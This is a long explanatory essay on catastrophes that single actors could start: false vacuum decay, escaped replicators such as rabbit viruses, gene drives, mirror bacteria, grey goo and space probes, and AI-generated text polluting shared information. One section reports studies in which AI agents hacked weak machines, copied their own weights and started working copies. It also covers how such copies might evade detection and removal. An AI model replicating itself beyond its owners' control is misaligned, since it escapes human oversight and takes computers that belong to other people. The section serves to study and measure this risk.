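Distance offers little protection against false vacuum decay. The vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space, including the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. A field can be stuck in a state that has less energy than nearby states but is not the lowest of all, like a boulder in a high valley with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. Physicists call such a state a false vacuum. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* explains that the field can escape by quantum tunnelling, a random jump to the far side of the hill without the energy to climb it.

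The change would begin in a tiny region, and most such regions would vanish immediately. A bubble of the deeper vacuum gains energy from its volume but has to pay for its wall. If the wall costs σ per unit of area and the new vacuum releases ε per unit of volume, a bubble of radius R has energy

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

When a small bubble expands, its wall takes up more energy than its interior releases, so the bubble shrinks away. Beyond R = 2σ/ε, expansion releases more energy than the wall takes up, and the bubble grows without limit. Bubbles in a fizzy drink must also reach a critical size to grow, so many of them start on the side of the glass, where the surface supplies part of the wall. The walls of a Higgs bubble are too thick for this formula to be exact, but the competition between volume and surface is the same.

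The released energy would push the wall to nearly the speed of light, so hardly any warning could arrive before it. Inside, particles would have different masses, and chemistry as we know it could not exist. The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably then collapse under its own gravity, which leaves little hope that some other form of life would arise there.

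A bubble could in principle form by itself. The Standard Model, physicists' best theory of particles, predicts a deeper vacuum if its equations hold at energies around a million or more times those of the LHC. But a 2018 calculation put the expected wait at 10¹³⁹ years and found, with 95% confidence, that it exceeds 10⁵⁸ years. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) covers newer work that shortens the wait by a factor of 10,000, which still leaves it far longer than the age of the universe. The practical worry is whether someone could start the decay.

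### Could anyone start it?

For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) put that question to 105 physicists and received 20 replies. Asked how likely it is that space is in a false vacuum, seven answered between 70% and 95%, seven answered 10% or less, and six answered 50%, often to mean that nobody can know. The average was 45.6%. Most respondents agreed that the Standard Model predicts a false vacuum but disagreed about whether to trust the model so far beyond the reach of experiments.

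They were then asked how likely it is that, if space is in a false vacuum, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven answered zero. Four of these reasoned that the hot early universe, or some natural event since, would already have triggered it. Five answered between 90% and 100%, reasoning that a determined civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything that physical law permits. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, but this is inconsistent with the individual answers they describe. The five answers of 90% or more, together with one of 50% and one of 10%, would make the average across all twenty respondents at least 25%.

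Both averages hide a split between respondents who think the feat impossible and respondents who think it almost certainly possible. The sample is also unrepresentative, because some physicists declined to take part for fear that the press would use the results against current colliders. The survey's authors suspect that the same fear lowered some answers.

*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, examines each possible method. Its author thinks there is about a 70% chance that the Higgs field has a deeper vacuum, based on a 90% chance that the measured particle masses imply one and an 80% chance that the Standard Model's prediction holds at such high energies.

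The most direct method is to build the bubble out of Higgs particles. This would take less than a kilojoule (about a quarter of a food calorie), but the energy would have to be packed into a space far smaller than a proton. Squeezing ordinary matter does not help, because its particles would be heavier in the deeper vacuum, so forming the bubble would take more energy. Collisions between a few particles almost never produce enough Higgs particles at once, and a hot fireball produces them in a jumble that almost never forms a bubble.

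The remaining option is a *coherent state*, in which many Higgs particles act as a single wave that closes in on one point from all sides. An engineer might try to make it by colliding muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron, in an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The accelerator looks possible in principle, but ordinary collisions produce Higgs particles that each travel in a definite direction, plus a lot of debris that would spoil the wave. To avoid both problems, each muon would have to be spread over the whole shell of the incoming wave and matched with a partner spread in the same way. The author calls preparing even one such pair "completely fantastical", and gives an advanced civilisation a 10% chance of managing the whole process.

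A tiny black hole might instead seed the bubble, as the side of the glass does in a fizzy drink. Physicists disagree about whether this works, and the author gives it a 20% chance. Making the black hole might require collisions at the Planck energy, about a thousand trillion times that of the LHC. With present methods, the accelerator would have to be tens of thousands of light years long. Stronger electric fields would shorten it, and Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* considers one the size of the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around the solar system. The beams would then almost always miss because the target is so small. The author thinks fixing this would probably take the resources of a galaxy and, if black holes can seed the bubble, gives it a 30% chance of success.

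The last method would trigger vacuum decay without involving the Higgs field. Many physicists expect a theory of quantum gravity, which would describe gravity at the smallest scales, to allow a large number of different vacuums, in which case ours is unlikely to be the one with the lowest energy. The author puts the chance of this at 80% and the chance that someone could trigger such a decay at 20%, but notes that nobody seems to have studied how.

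| Method | Chance that physics allows it | Chance that an advanced civilisation could do it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent Higgs state | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Black hole as seed | 70% × 20% = 14% | 30% | 4.2% |
| Quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The two Higgs methods together give 0.70 × (0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.112, or about 11%. If that is independent of the 16% for quantum gravity, the chance that at least one method works is

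1 − (1 − 0.112) × (1 − 0.16) = 0.254

or about 25%. Every input is one person's judgement. The independence is also doubtful, since a civilisation that could master one method would be more likely to master another. If the successes overlapped completely, the total would be only 16%. The method that contributes most is also the one that physicists understand least.

However, the essay weakens the argument that nature would already have caused such a disaster if it were possible. Cosmic rays show that collisions between two particles are safe up to very high energies, including those of any collider now in prospect. They provide almost no evidence about bringing many particles together in a precise arrangement, because that never happens by accident. Evidence from the early universe is also weaker than it sounds, since physicists have direct evidence only for temperatures far below those at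 which the Higgs field might change.

A small owner on Earth could do none of this. But an owner with 1% of the reachable universe would have tens of millions of galaxies, so it could easily supply a project that needs one whole galaxy.

### A hundred billion chances

Jordan Stone, the survey's lead author, argued in a 2025 essay that settling the galaxy would make a disaster of this kind almost inevitable. Suppose that N actors each have an independent chance p of causing it. The chance that at least one does is

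1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The Milky Way has roughly 100 billion star systems. If each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the disaster over some period, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%, and at one in ten billion each it rises to 99.995%. Keeping the total below 1% would require each system's risk to be below one in ten trillion.

The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Stone, pointed out that settling more planets reduces the risk of extinction at first. He imagined that each planet has a 10% chance per century of wiping itself out and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out every planet. People can resettle a dead planet as long as another survives. With one planet, the risk of extinction is about 10% per century. With six, it falls to about seven in a million, its lowest point, because each planet after the sixth adds more danger than protection. With a million planets, it is 63%.

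These figures assume that the disaster is physically possible. The same physics applies in every star system, so adding actors does not make it more likely that the disaster is possible. If there is a 25% chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay, the two totals above fall to 2.4% and 25%, and no number of actors can raise them past 25%. A reply to Stone made the same point with a coin that might have heads on both sides. A long run of heads suggests that tails was never possible, and surviving for a long time would similarly suggest that the universe is safe, though Tegmark and Bostrom caution that only survivors are around to notice.

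Stone lists ten dangers: vacuum decay, strangelets, the decay of ordinary particles, time travel, changes to the constants of physics, contact with other universes, the collapse of civilisation, hostile aliens, superintelligence and self-replicating probes. Stone guesses that the list covers less than half of the dangers that exist. For most of the exotic physics, Stone used a placeholder 10% chance that each danger is possible. For vacuum decay Stone used 50%, and a commenter objected that the survey's figure of that size was for whether a false vacuum exists, not whether anyone could trigger its decay. Stone answered that arbitrarily advanced technology could do whatever physics permits. The commenter replied that physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody can build one because the observable universe holds only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

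The calculation also assumes that the actors decide independently. If advanced civilisations tend to arrive at the same values, or all run copies of one AI system, there may in effect be only a few decisions instead of 100 billion. Stone later described such convergence as one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. But it would have to be almost complete, since one exception in a million would still leave 100,000 star systems that differed. The actors would also have to converge on leaving the universe intact. Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galaxy is to end enormous suffering in it, and a civilisation could conclude by careful moral reasoning that it should do so.

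### The unilateralist's curse

Careful, well-meaning people can cause a disaster by misjudging a risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV while working on a vaccine, and have to decide whether to publish. If each scientist judges independently and any one of them can publish, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the outcome.

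Suppose an experiment would do net harm, and each laboratory's estimate of its value is off by an independent random amount. If the typical error is as large as the harm itself, and the errors follow a bell curve, one laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the experiment worthwhile. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. The risk rises even if no laboratory becomes more reckless, because there are more chances for one of them to be badly wrong.

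Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence or follow a majority vote. Someone who cannot consult the others should be more reluctant to act, because if acting alone makes the difference, everyone else has presumably decided against it. The reverse problem arises when any one party can block a project. If every court in the world could have stopped the LHC, the most fearful judge would have decided for everyone, and physicists might have lost a safe and useful machine.

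Sharing evidence is much harder between stars, since sending a question across the Milky Way and getting an answer could take up to 200,000 years. The advice also doesn't help against the rivals Carlsmith describes, who do not mind putting everyone at risk.

### Could some galaxies escape?

Several people who replied to Stone hoped that civilisations would spread too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. Moving apart quickly would not be enough, because two ships that leave in opposite directions at 70% of light speed separate at only 94% of it, as measured from either ship, so a bubble travelling at nearly light speed could catch both. But because the universe is expanding, light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies more than about 17 billion light years away, and neither would a bubble.

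*Destroying the universe* includes a simple model of what this limit would save. Settlers spread from one galaxy at the speed of light, and some of the galaxies they reach start a bubble at once. Let n be the expected number of bubbles within the limit, and r a galaxy's distance from the starting point as a fraction of the limit. In this model the galaxy survives with probability

exp(−n(1 − r²)/8)

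With one expected bubble, about 95% of the settled galaxies survive on average. This falls to 64% with ten expected bubbles and about 11% with a hundred. Most of the survivors are at the outer edge, because a bubble that starts behind the frontier never catches up with settlers who move at the same speed. At the centre, the chance of surviving a hundred bubbles is about four in a million.

Real settlers would have to travel slower than light. They could still stay slightly ahead of the bubbles if each galaxy took some time to build the equipment that starts one. With a delay of a million years, the frontier would have to move at more than 99.99% of light speed to escape. By Sandberg's formula for probes launched with pure energy, that would leave only about 1% of a civilisation's mass for the probes themselves. If the frontier moves too slowly, the bubbles overtake it, and almost nothing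 survives as the number of bubbles grows. Owners who feared one another's experiments would therefore have another reason to join the race that Hanson describes, and to use nearly everything they had to gain speed.

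## What happens when self-copying machines or organisms escape their owner?

A single infected animal can start a plague, whereas triggering vacuum decay might take the resources of a whole galaxy. A self-replicator needs its owner's resources only at the start, because after escaping it grows on land, bodies or computers that belong to other people.

### How copying changes the arithmetic

Let R be the average number of successors that each copy leaves while it still has plenty to live on. Suppose ten copies escape and a generation lasts a week. If R is 0.9, the ten leave nine, the nine leave about eight, and the line dies out after a total of

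10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 copies

If R is 2, there are about 10 million copies after 20 weeks and 10 billion after 30. Growth slows only when the copies run short of food, hosts or space.

The size of the release matters a great deal when R is below 1, because releasing 1,000 copies instead of ten does 100 times as much damage. When R is 2, the larger release reaches any given number of copies less than seven weeks sooner, and an owner a thousand times smaller than a rival is only ten weeks behind.

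The line of a single escaped copy can die out by chance even if each copy makes more than one successor on average. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the line dies out 20% of the time when the average is 2 and 82% of the time when it is 1.1. A laboratory that has had several harmless escapes may therefore just have been lucky.

If each copy of a replicator makes R new copies on average, its victims must block more than 1 − 1/R of them to stop it, so that each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average. That is more than half of the new copies if R is 2 and more than 90% if R is 10. The victims also have to do this everywhere the replicator can live, because any surviving group can start growing again.

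R depends on the surroundings as well as on the replicator. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, Australian scientists who wanted to kill wild rabbits first released the myxoma virus in very dry country, where it hardly spread because there were no mosquitoes to carry it. Later trials took place in wetter areas, and from December 1950 the virus spread from the Murray Valley across much of south-eastern Australia in one summer.

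### The virus that crossed the water

The best-documented escape involves another rabbit virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. The disease was first noticed in 1984, after outbreaks among domestic rabbits in China. It kills most infected rabbits within 24 to 60 hours. Australia's wild rabbits, descended from European ones, damage farmland and crowd out native species, so scientists brought the virus into high-security quarantine there. They spent several years checking that it infected only European rabbits, then began experiments in pens on Wardang Island, about 4 km off the coast of South Australia.

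Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, reconstructed the virus's escape. On 23 September 1995 it spread from one pen to another, and by the next day it had probably infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area. It reached the mainland around 1 October, but nobody confirmed a case there until 12 October, when searchers found a dead rabbit at Point Pearce. By then it may already have been at Yunta and Gum Creek, more than 300 km from the island, and it was certainly there by 22 October.

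Officials had a plan, Operation Garter, to stop the virus if it escaped to the mainland, but the plan failed, according to *Australia's War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015), a review of a book on the episode. The virus arrived eleven days before the first confirmed case, and that delay may have been enough to defeat any plan. By 11 November the virus was on uninhabited Spilsby Island, 20 km offshore, and by 17 December it had reached Tailem Bend, 210 km east of Wardang Island. Within 12 months it was established across the country.

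Flies probably carried the virus across the four kilometres of sea, which a rabbit could not have crossed. In laboratory experiments, blowflies that fed on infected rabbit liver left droppings containing enough virus to infect a rabbit, and the virus survived in the flies for up to nine days.

Rabbit numbers fell by 60% nationwide, but the effect varied widely from place to place. *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* reports an initial fall of more than 90%, and later average reductions of 67% in drier areas and 28% in wetter ones. This is partly because rabbits in cool, wet regions often carry a harmless related virus that gives them some immunity.

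Clearing the virus from one property would not have helped for long. Schwensow and colleagues compared virus samples from 63 rabbits that had died at one site over many years, and found that one year's virus seldom closely resembled the previous year's. The virus apparently died out locally and came back from somewhere else.

Many Australian farmers were pleased, and the government began officially releasing the virus in 1996. In southern Europe, however, the same virus is a menace because wild rabbits are a major food for the endangered Iberian lynx. In 1997 a farmer allegedly smuggled the virus into New Zealand and illegally released it. According to Effler, other farmers reportedly made infected "rabbit smoothies" in blenders instead of helping the government contain the outbreak. As in the unilateralist's curse, the people keenest to release the virus made the decision for the whole country.

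The Wardang virus was a fairly easy test of containment because the scientists understood it well, it did not harm people, and it was held on an island. It still escaped and crossed the sea within about a week.

### Genes that favour themselves

An ordinary gene in a stable population has an R of 1, because each animal leaves two surviving offspring on average and each of them has a 50% chance of inheriting a given copy. A *gene drive* uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to copy itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it. If 95% do, R is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9.

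A drive can therefore spread even while it harms its carriers. With R at 1.9, it can still spread if it reduces their offspring by up to 47%. If it reduces them by 10%, R falls to 1.71. If the number of offspring again varies at random, one released carrier's line dies out about 30% of the time, and the chance that the lines of ten carriers all die out is less than one in 100,000. These figures assume that the carriers mate freely with wild animals.

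*Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) used mathematical models based on existing measurements and found that even the least effective drives reported at the time would probably be highly invasive. Some animals have, or develop, versions of the target gene that the drive cannot cut. Several earlier reports had concluded that this resistance would keep drives from invading wild populations, but in the models it only kept a drive from reaching every animal in a large population. A drive that reaches most of a neighbouring country's animals and then fades may still do serious harm there.

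A gene drive used in New Zealand could plausibly spread to Australia. In 2016 New Zealand announced a plan to eliminate all its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and it was reportedly considering gene drives. Its possums came from Australia, where they are native, so a few that carried a gene drive across the Tasman Sea could threaten the species there. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned of accidental spread and called for open international discussion before anyone used the technology.

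Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, note that standard gene drives have no mechanism to confine them to one population. The newer, safer designs they assessed spread only where carriers exceed a certain share of the population. Below that threshold R is less than 1, so a drive carried by a few strays dies out, and someone who wanted to alter a neighbour's animals would need the resources for a large release.

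### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A *mirror bacterium* would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because all of these molecules would have to reverse at once.

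In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should make a mirror organism. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates. Some had hoped for years to create mirror life, and most were sceptical of the danger at first.

Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and would often fail to recognise reversed ones. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. A healthy body clears the bacteria that regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. Plants and other animals also seem to rely on defences that depend on molecular shape, so one strain might infect a very wide range of species.

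Outside the body, the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many predators might be unable to eat them, and the antibiotics that rival microbes make might not work on them. Much natural food would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, which would be a handicap, but their numbers would still grow if births exceeded deaths. Suppose a natural strain is holding steady. A mirror strain that divided half as fast and died a tenth as often would produce about five new cells for each one that died.

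A designer could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but some cells might escape this safeguard. If it failed in one cell in a billion, a litre of dense culture, with around a trillion cells, would contain about a thousand that could survive without the nutrient. Adamala and colleagues add that once anyone had made a safeguarded strain, someone else could fairly easily make one without the safeguard. They think drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

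The evidence on mirror bacteria is indirect, drawn from studies of mirror molecules and knowledge of ordinary bacteria, and nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. Immune systems might cope better than expected, and mirror bacteria might mostly starve. Adamala and colleagues accept that their analysis is uncertain but argue that creating mirror bacteria would bring little benefit, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

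Some biologists have objected that the warning comes decades too early and could discourage useful chemistry. The Science article says mirror life is at least a decade away, and two of its signatories later gave 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years and quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" Kate Adamala, who once worked towards mirror cells, told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list the remaining steps.

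Adamala and colleagues want governments to ban research that aims to create mirror organisms and funders to refuse to support it. They also want controls on a few of the components that researchers would make just before such an organism. They recommend no new limits on most research into mirror molecules, including possible drugs. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the proposals, and that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Much of the later debate has been about how early in the research the restrictions should begin.

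### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Anyone with access to the file can easily copy it. To spread without human help, a system would also have to find a computer, get into it, start itself there and avoid removal.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these abilities with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench, and its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the whole sequence unnoticed. If an escape took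 four steps and each worked 60% of the time, only 13% of attempts would succeed, although a system could keep trying if nobody noticed it.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported that, in a laboratory, its AI agents had broken into deliberately weak computers, copied their own weights across and started a working copy, which then attacked the next computer. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate rose in a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from zero to 33% for OpenAI's. Palisade had told the agents to replicate and given them the tools. Outside experts pointed out that moving a file of more than 100 gigabytes through a monitored network would attract attention.

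*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) agrees that the size of current large models would make secret copying easy to detect, but warns that better hardware and algorithms could change this. Copying smaller models may be harder to detect. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether such models could run on cheap household devices. They found that a small model could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also ran a larger model across 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, a speed at which a thousand tokens of reasoning takes about 43 minutes.

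In a simulated network of eight devices, one openly available model completed the full cycle, and copies reached all eight in four of five trials. The devices had no password protection, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because it was too big for them. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, responded that the experiments showed no hacking or self-replication and that the researchers had set them up to succeed.

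Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a model running entirely on such devices. The trial tested whether a model could direct the copying, not whether the copies could then direct more. But Zhou and Freeman expect that by the end of 2026 small models will match the one that succeeded, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Self-contained replicators might follow soon after.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to double in days. If it doubled every three days, it could go from one device to a million in two months. A software update can bring R below 1 on every protected device at once, which no vaccine could do for Australia's rabbits. However, many cheap devices never get updates, and an AI replicator could work out how to use an unfamiliar device, which ordinary malicious software cannot do. Switching off a single machine would not stop it either.

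### Machines that eat the biosphere

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying robots might spread like pollen and reduce living things to dust, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such robots. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast they could work, using the growth formula

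M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass released, M the mass after time t, and τ the time a robot needs to build its own mass. He took τ as 100 seconds and the smallest plausible robot as 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon. A single robot and its descendants would take about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours, to turn all of it into robots. A tonne of robots, nearly 600 billion billion times as many, would still take 46 minutes.

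Self-copying robots drifting on the wind from one place would need almost a month to cover the globe, although an attacker could release them in many places. Heat would limit them more, as it limits industry. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of robots would release about 100 million joules. A final doubling that took 17 minutes would heat the Earth's surface to around 2,000 K, hot enough to burn the robots' food. To keep the warming to 4 °C, which he thought climatologists would notice at once, the final doubling would have to last about 20 months.

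Freitas's 20 months looks too long, because he counts heat from converting the whole mass of living things. Only the carbon, 23% of that mass, would end up in robots, and the last doubling would make only half of them. If the rest released no heat, the last doubling would take a little over two months. The robots would still be detectable, since 4 °C of warming in his model means about 20 W/m² of extra heat. That is nearly 15 times the Earth's present energy imbalance, and satellites can detect far less. Robots that worked very slowly to stay hidden would also have to consume living matter faster than it regrows. Freitas put the regrowth rate at between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year.

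The most worrying case Freitas considered was a robot that floats in the air and runs on sunlight. He assumed instruments would detect the robots once they dimmed the Sun by 1%. A growing cloud of them would reach that level after 1.85 days and block sunlight completely after two days. That would leave about three and a half hours to respond, so defenders would need their own machines ready beforehand. Freitas recommended infrared satellites to watch for hot spots, research on defences, and an immediate moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. He thought robots able to eat the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident.

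The computer scientist Bill Joy warned that a defensive shield able to hunt down replicators might itself attack living things. In response to calls to abandon the whole field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a ban would fail to stop the research and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might build defences.

### Probes that could fill a galaxy

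A self-replicating space probe would land on an asteroid, mine it, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. The physicist Freeman Dyson raised the general danger in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote. He assumed that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines within the next century.

If each probe left two successors, 37 generations would produce enough probes to send one to each of the Milky Way's 100 billion star systems. Travel would take much longer than copying, since a probe moving at a tenth of light speed needs about a million years to cross the galaxy. Hostile probes could kill young civilisations before those civilisations could defend themselves. Jordan Stone, who lists such machines among galactic dangers, put the chance that they would end a galactic civilisation at 75%, which implies that a single release by anyone could sterilise the galaxy.

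A commenter replied that an advanced civilisation could probably watch for such machines and destroy what they built before it became dangerous. The arithmetic of replication gives this some support. If each probe launched ten successors, defenders would have to stop more than 90% of them, which sounds feasible where every star system has an owner on guard. Warnings would also travel faster than the probes. If someone saw a launch 1,000 light years away and signalled at once, the defenders would have 9,000 years to prepare for probes moving at a tenth of light speed, but only about ten years for probes at 99% of light speed.

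Much therefore depends on when the release happens. In an empty galaxy, probes could multiply for thousands of years before they met any resistance. Stone agreed that a careful civilisation might find a solution, but worried that one hasty mission could launch first. Defenders would then have to catch up with machines that were already copying themselves.

A settled galaxy would also contain places where outsiders cannot look. An owner with 1% of the Milky Way would hold a billion star systems and could build probes in all of them before releasing any. If each system launched a million, the rest of the galaxy would face an average of about 10,000 probes per star system, even if none copied itself on the way.

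## How does one actor's output degrade the information everyone relies on?

Owners on guard against hostile probes would need warnings they could believe. People on Earth already depend on reports they cannot check, about medicines, wars or the safety of software. Much of this information comes from a shared stock of web pages, forums, reference works and free code. Anyone can add to the stock, and making an item now often takes less work than checking one.

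Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, describes the scientific literature as an "information commons", a shared resource that nobody owns. Unlike the grass in Hardin's pasture, an article is not used up when someone reads it, but readers' time and trust can run out. Someone who opens a false or empty article loses time and has less reason to believe the next one, even if it is true.

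### What cheap output costs a reader

Suppose a site holds 100 reliable items and some worthless ones, and nobody can tell whether an item is reliable without a ten-minute check. A reader looking for an answer checks items at random until one proves reliable. If p is the share of items that are reliable, this takes 1/p checks on average.

| Worthless items | Reliable share | Checks per answer | Time per answer |
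|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 1.25 | 12.5 minutes |
| 100 | 50% | 2 | 20 minutes |
| 900 | 10% | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 9,900 | 1% | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

If an answer is worth an hour of the reader's time, searching stops being worthwhile once more than 500 worthless items are mixed in with 100 reliable ones. The reliable items still exist, but they no longer help the reader, and authors who lose their readers may stop writing.

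Each worthless item adds six seconds to every search. Over a million searches, that adds up to nearly 1,700 hours of other people's time, and the producer may have spent a fraction of a cent making the item.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models this spillover as congestion that raises everyone's search costs. In the model, people can end up worse off even if they settle every dispute about who owns what. The harm grows more slowly than in the example above, because search costs rise only with the logarithm of the volume, so each extra item does less damage than the one before.

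A good filter slows the damage but does not end it. Suppose there are 100 reliable items and 900 worthless ones, and software removes 90% of the worthless items but also 10% of the reliable ones. That leaves 90 of each, so the reliable share rises from 10% to 50%. If the number of worthless items grows ninefold, to 8,100, the reliable share after filtering falls back to 10%. At 9,900 worthless items, it is only 8%.

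In Zhang and Zhang's model (*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, 2025), AI replaces labour in low-quality writing but only assists it in high-quality writing. Low-quality writing therefore becomes almost free while high-quality writing stays expensive, which is a reason to expect low-quality writing to make up a larger share of the total.

### A quarter of the web

By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues' *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share was close to zero before 2022, grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

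In a Pew Research Center essay, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. They used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. Limiting the count to English should have raised their figure, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text more common in English. The gap probably comes mostly from method, because Pew counted the pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also adjusted for pages it wrongly flagged or missed.

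Estimates for new material are closer to one another. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same share for new websites in mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has stayed at about half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

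Readers probably see less AI text than the totals suggest. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reports that most AI-written articles do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers.

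AI text is not necessarily worthless. Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples of websites and found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread, though with only 33 samples they could have missed a modest decline. They also found that about three quarters of American adults believed AI was exposing them to more false information online. AI-written pages resembled one another 33% more than other pages did, and their tone was about twice as positive. The researchers' main worry is that readers who cannot tell what is real will start to discount everything.

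Volunteers who have to read whatever strangers send them bear a heavier load. The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program that runs inside billions of devices, used to pay people who found security flaws in the program. In 2025 only about one report in twenty described a real flaw, and many of the rest described plausible flaws invented by chatbots. LWN, a news site for programmers, reported that the project ended the payments in January 2026 because of the volume of this "slop".

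Better AI has since made reports more useful. According to Stenberg's blog, the team later worked through 45 findings from an AI tool. Five were real security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the matter backwards. The 11% rate of real security flaws was below the average for reports in 2026. Findings of that quality add to the information everyone shares, though the maintainers still had to drop other work to check them.

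Wikipedia's editors went further than curl's maintainers and, on 20 March 2026, prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite English-language articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes months of heated debate before the ban, and Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The previous rule covered only articles that AI had written from scratch. Editors may still use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing if they check the result, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

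A commons can also decline because people stop contributing. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) cites a finding that six months after ChatGPT appeared, activity there had fallen 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to get. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer stays private, and the next person with the same problem can't find it on the open web.

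### Does AI text spoil the AI trained on it?

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so polluted text can end up in the training data of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024) reported that training indiscriminately on earlier models' output causes irreversible defects, an effect they called *model collapse*. The rarest parts of the original data disappear first.

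Much of the degradation that comes from training models on other models' output is due to chance. Suppose one phrase in 1,000 in the original data contains a dialect word. A model learns this frequency perfectly, then writes 1,000 phrases to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears in them, in which case the successor doesn't learn it and cannot pass it on. Common words survive, so each generation writes more like the average than the one before.

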